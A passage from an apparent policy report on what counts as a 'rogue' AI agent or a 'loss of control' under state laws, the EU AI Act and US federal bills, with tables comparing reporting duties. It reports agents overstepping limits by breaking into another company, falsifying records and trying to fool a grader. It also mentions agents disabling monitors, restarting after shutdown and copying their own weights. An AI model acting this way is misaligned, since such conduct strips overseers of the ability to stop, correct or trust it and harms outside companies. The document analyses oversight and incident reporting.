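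The simple rule would raise too many alarms. If one action in 1,000 oversteps a permission by accident, the firm with 20 agents from the earlier example would have about 29 "rogue" incidents a day, or roughly 10,500 a year. If one of those was a real attempt to escape control, a reviewer would have to pick it out from thousands of accidents, and a tired reviewer, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, would probably miss it. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* reports that a deceptive agent's individual actions can each appear legitimate, so the rule is also harder to apply than it looks.

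Those who prefer a late threshold want to avoid false alarms of this kind. Stix and colleagues fear that "crying wolf" over minor events would lead people to dismiss loss of control as remote and speculative. Another reason for a late threshold is to reserve the word "rogue" for cases that need a different response. An owner who can switch an agent off can usually deal with it by revoking a password and fixing the fault, but if nobody can switch it off, the response may need hosting companies, banks and several governments.

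A threshold based on damage is reached too late for that response. Suppose that each copy of the self-copying agent in the previous section, whose numbers double every five days, does $1,000 of damage. After 50 days the damage is about $1 million, which scores 41 on Apollo's scale and is low in the range for deviations. The total doesn't reach $1.4 billion until day 102, when there are 1.4 million copies to remove. Stix and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to tell when control was lost until the harm appears.

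Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5, much like those governments use for terrorism, rather than a single threshold. At Level 1, warning signs appear only in research and controlled tests. At Level 2, isolated incidents occur in real use, and at Level 3 they form a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, or a single case that combines three or more of the seven warning signs, and by then the systems may already be in use at scale. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures don't work.

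The levels describe the state of the whole field, so an owner can't use them directly to classify a single agent. They are also hard to apply to the July incident. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents acquired resources without permission, concealed some of their actions and harmed a real company, which looks more like Level 4. The institute takes no position on the field's current level.

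Active evasion is a better threshold for calling an agent rogue than either a breach of permissions or a billion dollars of damage. It can be visible on the first day, when an agent disables a monitor or starts a copy of itself after somebody shuts it down, and it excludes accidental oversteps. An owner who finds an ordinary fault can send the agent a correction and read its log, but an owner who finds evasion can't rely on either and should cut the agent off from outside. However, an investigator who applies this threshold has to rule out innocent explanations and say whose control the agent was evading.

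### Reporting the four components instead

An assessor could avoid the whole dispute by dropping the word and reporting how well the responsible people can see, stop, redirect and trace the agent. For the six cases, the report might look like this:

| Case | Whose control | See | Stop | Redirect | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail deleter | Owner | Good | Poor by phone, good at the computer | Poor | Good |
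| Forgotten bot | The joinery | Poor | Good, once someone looks | Probably good | Good |
| Intruders | OpenAI | Poor | Good for the tests, incomplete for the models | Poor | Poor |
| Self-funded agent | Four hosts | Partial | Poor unless all four act together | None | Agent known, no owner |
| Criminal's agent | The criminal | Good | Good | Good | Poor for victims |
| Stolen model | The thief | Good | Good | Good | Poor for victims |
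| Stolen model | The developer | None | None | None | Poor |

The table shows similarities that the word "rogue" hides. The forgotten bot and the intruders are very different agents, but in both cases the owner wasn't watching, and better monitoring would have helped. Yue instead needed a stop command that worked from her phone. The stolen model has two rows because its thief has nearly all the control that its developer has lost, and a single verdict on the model would leave out either the thief or the developer.

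This approach can also mislead, because the criminal's agent scores well on three of the four components, and a reader who saw only the scores might think a responsible person controlled it. Assessors therefore also have to describe the harm and state who controls the agent. The resulting report is longer than a one-word label, which is a drawback when an engineer urgently needs to persuade a hosting company to act. "Rogue" conveys urgency quickly, and people will keep using it even if assessors prefer a fuller description.

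The hosting company will need more than an urgent request before it cuts off a paying customer. If an engineer reports that an agent has restarted itself twice since its owner shut it down, and that the owner wants it suspended, the company has a reason to act and a claim it can check. It will also understand what she means if she calls the agent rogue.

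## Judging whether an event counts as loss of control in law

Several statutes and bills use the phrase "loss of control" and attach deadlines and fines to it. A developer's lawyer therefore has less freedom over wording than an engineer, who can ask a hosting company to suspend an agent by describing what it did, without calling it "rogue". The legal definitions differ widely. One bill would cover an assistant that breaks an internal rule, while the American state laws passed so far mostly apply only after somebody has been hurt.

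### State laws that require an injury

In *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, the California Legislature requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them out, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
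- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". This rarely matters, because the law also requires an injury, which excludes most disputed events however the phrase is defined. The loss of Summer Yue's emails and the joinery's runaway script injured nobody, and no injuries have been reported from the break-in at Hugging Face.

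The definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An agent that evades control but causes only $900 million in property damage therefore does not meet the definition. Intangible property counts, so destroyed data could count toward the $1 billion.

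New York at first chose a much lower threshold. The State Assembly's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defined a "safety incident" to include a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The escape of a model's weights or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls could also count. Nobody had to be hurt, but the incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

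Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment before signing that version in December 2025, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the clause about acting without a user's request and adopts California's four categories almost word for word. It also cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

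The dropped clause was loosely worded. An agent decides most of its own steps, so somebody could argue that opening a web page its user never mentioned was behaviour "other than at the request of a user". The requirement for evidence of increased risk would have excluded nearly all such cases. But the clause described what most people mean by losing control of an AI agent, and nothing in the amended law replaces it.

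Illinois also followed California. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text contains the same four categories, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that the signed version still ties loss of control to death or injury.

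The states differ more on timing. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Illinois requires the developer to report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. All three states require the developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law is already in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

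### Europe's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act has no separate reporting category for loss of control. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must instead report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
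- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, explains why the Act's definition of a "serious incident" fits AI models badly. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI *systems*, which are models set up for some use. After ChatGPT appeared, they added rules for the *models* themselves but didn't adapt the definition. It covers harm to property, but in the rules for systems "property" seems to mean physical objects, so an agent that breaks into a company's servers and copies its code may not have caused a serious incident.

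The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that do not bind courts. They classify serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as examples. LawAI argues that the prefix "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which does not bind courts either, has similar wording and gives the developers that have voluntarily signed it, including OpenAI, five days to make a first report of such a breach.

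The Code also describes loss of control as the risk that people will lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That ability is close to what earlier sections called steerability and interruptibility, and the description doesn't require an injury. However, it identifies risks for signatories to assess and reduce, and doesn't make every such loss reportable. LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that a loss of control, or a material increase in the risk of one, must be reported.

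The duty may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, because the Act mainly applies to models on the EU market. LawAI thinks this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but not about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In that incident, OpenAI's agents flooded the library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

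Other countries offer less to compare. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles, but it is guidance, not law. The British amendment on emergency shutdown described earlier does not use the term "loss of control", and whether it applies depends on the damage an AI system does.

### Three federal bills in the United States

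Members of Congress have proposed broader definitions, though none of the following bills has become law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any one of seven things:

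- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- alters its operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

Only the last item mentions harm. If the bookkeeper tells the purchasing agent never to order on Sundays and it orders a box of screws on a Sunday, the order is a loss-of-control scenario under S. 2938. The definition's breadth is less of a problem because the bill doesn't require anyone to report these events. The bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy to measure how likely they are. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

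Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the definition much greater consequences. The draft of 13 July 2026 defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include a system subverting a monitor, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July.

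A loss-of-control scenario is one of four "covered incidents" under Lieu's bill. The others are interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could also order the company to take proportionate action, up to shutting the technology down.

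The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators. The Secretary would have to check that the shutdown had happened.

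The order depends on a finding that a covered incident has occurred, so the emergency power doesn't extend to a danger that officials merely expect. The draft requires the Secretary to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, when there is only a credible risk, but these are abilities that companies might have to build.

The 22 July draft of Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has no bill number, copies California's four categories of reportable incidents but removes the injury requirement from two of them: theft of a frontier model's weights and "loss of control of such model". Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The draft still doesn't define loss of control, and without the injury requirement, developers would mainly have to argue about what the term means.

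### Questions to ask about an event

Someone judging an event can save time by asking these questions in order, because a "no" to any of the first five usually ends the inquiry under that text:

1. Was the text in force at the time, and does it apply in that place?
2. Is the model covered? Most of the American texts use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.
3. Does the duty fall on anyone involved? It usually falls on the model's developer, not on the operator or host.
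4. Did the event happen outside any exempt testing?
5. Was the harm serious enough, if the text requires harm?
6. When did the clock start, and how long does the responsible party have?

| Text | Covered model | Who must report | Testing exempt? | Harm needed for loss of control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Only for deception | Death or bodily injury | 15 days |
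| RAISE Act (New York) | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developer | Only for deception | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Only for deception | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours |
| AI Act (EU) | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider | No | One of the serious harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach on the Commission's reading | Without undue delay |
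| S. 2938 (bill) | Any AI system | Nobody | No | None | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million of computing | Company that offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it | Yes | None | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Only for deception | None | 72 hours |

Suppose a hospital in California uses an agent running on a frontier model to schedule treatment. The agent ignores an order to stop and cancels a patient's dialysis, and the patient is injured. SB 53 covers the model, the event didn't happen in a test, and the patient suffered a bodily injury. The event probably counts as loss of control under the law because the agent kept going after someone tried to stop it.

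But the hospital doesn't have to report the incident under that law, because it didn't train the model. The developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 doesn't require the hospital to tell the developer, so if the hospital replaces the agent without doing so, the 15-day period may never begin.

### The Hugging Face incident under each text

OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, took private code and hurt nobody. The table shows whether each text would have required a report if it had been in force and had applied to OpenAI's models:

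| Text | Report required? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Possibly | Nobody was injured, so only the deception category could apply |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Probably | The agents went beyond their task, and important controls failed |
| AI Act, by its wording alone | Probably not | There was no physical damage |
| AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Probably | It was a serious cyberattack, and one of the two models was publicly released |
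| S. 2938 | No, though it was a loss-of-control scenario | The agents broke explicit rules, but the bill has no reporting duty |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | The attack began in a test but reached a real company |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | The agents escaped their controls, and the draft requires no injury |

Under the state laws, the deception category is a weak basis for a report. Some agents falsified records, but METR found that the agents it examined were trying to fool an automated grader, which may not count as one of the developer's controls. The deception would also have to show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. LawAI notes that public data doesn't show whether the model behind most of the attack was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 may not cover that model.

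The EU result depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out on 9 July, two days before the break-in, and ran only about 5% of the agents. OpenAI never meant to release the other model, so that model might not have triggered the duty by itself. LawAI argues that once Sol had brought the incident within the Act, a report that omitted the model behind most of the attack would hardly give the "relevant information" the Act requires.

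The testing exemption in the draft AI Kill Switch Act could exclude the best-known case of agents escaping human control, which happened during an OpenAI test. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment was plainly no longer controlled. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define, and a company could argue that this includes tests that go wrong. The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure of the case by eight days, so its drafters probably didn't have it in mind. They could fix this by ending the exemption as soon as an agent affects anyone outside the test.

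The bill's reference to an unintended goal causes another difficulty. OpenAI wanted its agents to retrieve the hidden codes, but not by attacking another company. A lawyer could argue that the attack wasn't loss of control because it was a forbidden method of pursuing an intended goal, though the bill's own examples, such as subverting a monitor, suggest that forbidden methods can count.

The start date of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. A 72-hour deadline from that date would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, but OpenAI told the public before either, on 21 July. OpenAI's responders had learned on 27 June that agents were using an internal service to get into the network. If the deadline had run from that date, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in,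 and a 15-day report on 12 July, in the middle of it.

Officials could have received that warning only if the definition covered an escape before it did any harm. They might still have done nothing, just as OpenAI's responders let the test continue.

### Proposals to widen California's definition

LawAI has three main criticisms of SB 53. The law's thresholds are too high or too uncertain, so it will often not cover an agent that escapes a sandbox and attacks another company, or a foreign state that steals a model's weights. Developers have to report only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The state also can't warn other developers that they may have the same weakness.

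LawAI would make four kinds of event reportable even if no harm results: theft of or tampering with unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, and damage to critical infrastructure. An investigator can observe these events, whereas a developer can only guess whether an incident shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The first three kinds would have covered the theft of a model, the escape of OpenAI's agents and the attack that followed.

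Because a wider duty to report can discourage companies from looking for incidents, LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable ways of detecting them. The reporting duty would also cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however little computing power went into them, and near misses that the developer considers important. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation, demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved and send confidential alerts to other developers. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years.

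California's government is considering a similar approach. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to assess several changes to state law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked about a kill switch for frontier models, which an independent organisation would regularly check to make sure it works.

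The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, tested procedures for shutting models down and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

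Even so, the change may be slow. California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of the legislature agree to make them urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028.

### The case against a broad definition

A broad reporting duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, much as a low threshold for "rogue" would overwhelm a firm's reviewer. At the error rate in that earlier example, a developer whose model runs a million agents would have to report 1.44 million incidents a day under the definition in S. 2938. If only one in 10,000 mattered, officials would have to find 144 serious cases among them each day.

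LawAI's categories would produce far fewer reports, but "circumvention of its developer's controls" might still include a coding agent that finds a harmless way around a blocked folder. A legislature could require immediate reports only when an agent affects an outsider or defeats a control meant to contain it, and let developers report the remaining cases as quarterly totals. Officials would still see a sudden rise in the total without having to read about each case.

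The other objection is that "loss of control" is vague. Chin and colleagues define control so widely that a missed business goal could count as losing some of it, while Stix and colleagues reserve the term for damage of at least $1.4 billion. A developer could choose either definition in good faith. But under the FRONTIER Act, each day a violation continues could bring another fine of up to $1 million, so a developer that wrongly decided an event wasn't a loss of control and stayed silent for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. Cautious companies would report nearly everything, and others would report almost nothing and argue about the definition later.

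California's legislators had predictability in mind. A statement quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 described the reportable events as "certain, carefully defined critical safety incidents". Requiring an injury does make the law more predictable, because an injury is easier to recognise than a loss of control. But it also excludes nearly every case that could serve as a warning. A list of observable events would be almost as predictable and would include an escape that hurt nobody.

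Under any definition, fear of punishment may also discourage companies from reporting incidents. LawAI suggests that the EU protect companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do, or at least treat a company that reports all its incidents as acting in good faith. This would help with honest mistakes, but it could also shelter a company that reports the same failure every month without fixing it, so the protection should depend on the company fixing the failures it reports.

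### Which agents the law reaches

None of these texts uses the four conditions from the start of the report, but each reaches some of them indirectly:

| Text | Unsupervised or unwatched | Ownerless | Evading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three state laws | Only after catastrophic harm | Only after injury or catastrophic harm, and through the model's developer | After injury, or if deception raises the risk of catastrophe |
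| AI Act | Only after serious harm | Same, through the model's provider | Also a serious cybersecurity breach, on the Commission's reading |
| S. 2938 | Only if it breaks its rules or exceeds its scope | Same | Yes, for testing purposes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it pursues an unintended goal or does great damage | Same, if a covered company supplies its model | Yes, outside structured testing |
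| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Unclear, and through the model's developer | Probably |

Under these texts, an owner's neglect is never enough by itself to count as loss of control. The joinery can forget its purchasing agent for years without creating a reportable incident, and if one did occur, the joinery wouldn't have to report it. That seems sensible for an agent that buys hinges, but it leaves a gap when a forgotten agent has access to patients' records. That case has to be dealt with under privacy and safety laws that don't mention loss of control.

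The law can reach an ownerless agent only through the company behind its model. If the agent calls a commercial model, that company can see the requests and may discover an incident. If the agent runs on published weights, the developer may still have a duty under SB 53 to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but it can't monitor copies running elsewhere, so it can't report an incident until somebody tells it about one. A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't help either, since the developer can't stop those copies.

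The agent itself can't have a duty to report. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or some other organisation or group of people, and software is none of these. The compute thresholds also exclude many models. The small models that might one day copy themselves across household devices would almost certainly fall far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵. So a line of small self-copying agents, which may be the hardest kind to stop, could spread for months without these laws requiring anyone to report it.

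Other laws may still apply to whoever released such an agent. LawAI thinks the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, arguably covers break-ins by AI agents, though courts would first have to settle hard questions about intent. LawAI wants Congress to extend the statute to developers and deployers who recklessly cause such break-ins. Prosecutors could then charge those responsible, if they could identify them.

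For an agent with no known owner, the first report will probably come from a victim. All three state laws require a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. In California, officials must review reports from developers, but can choose whether to review those from the public, including victims.
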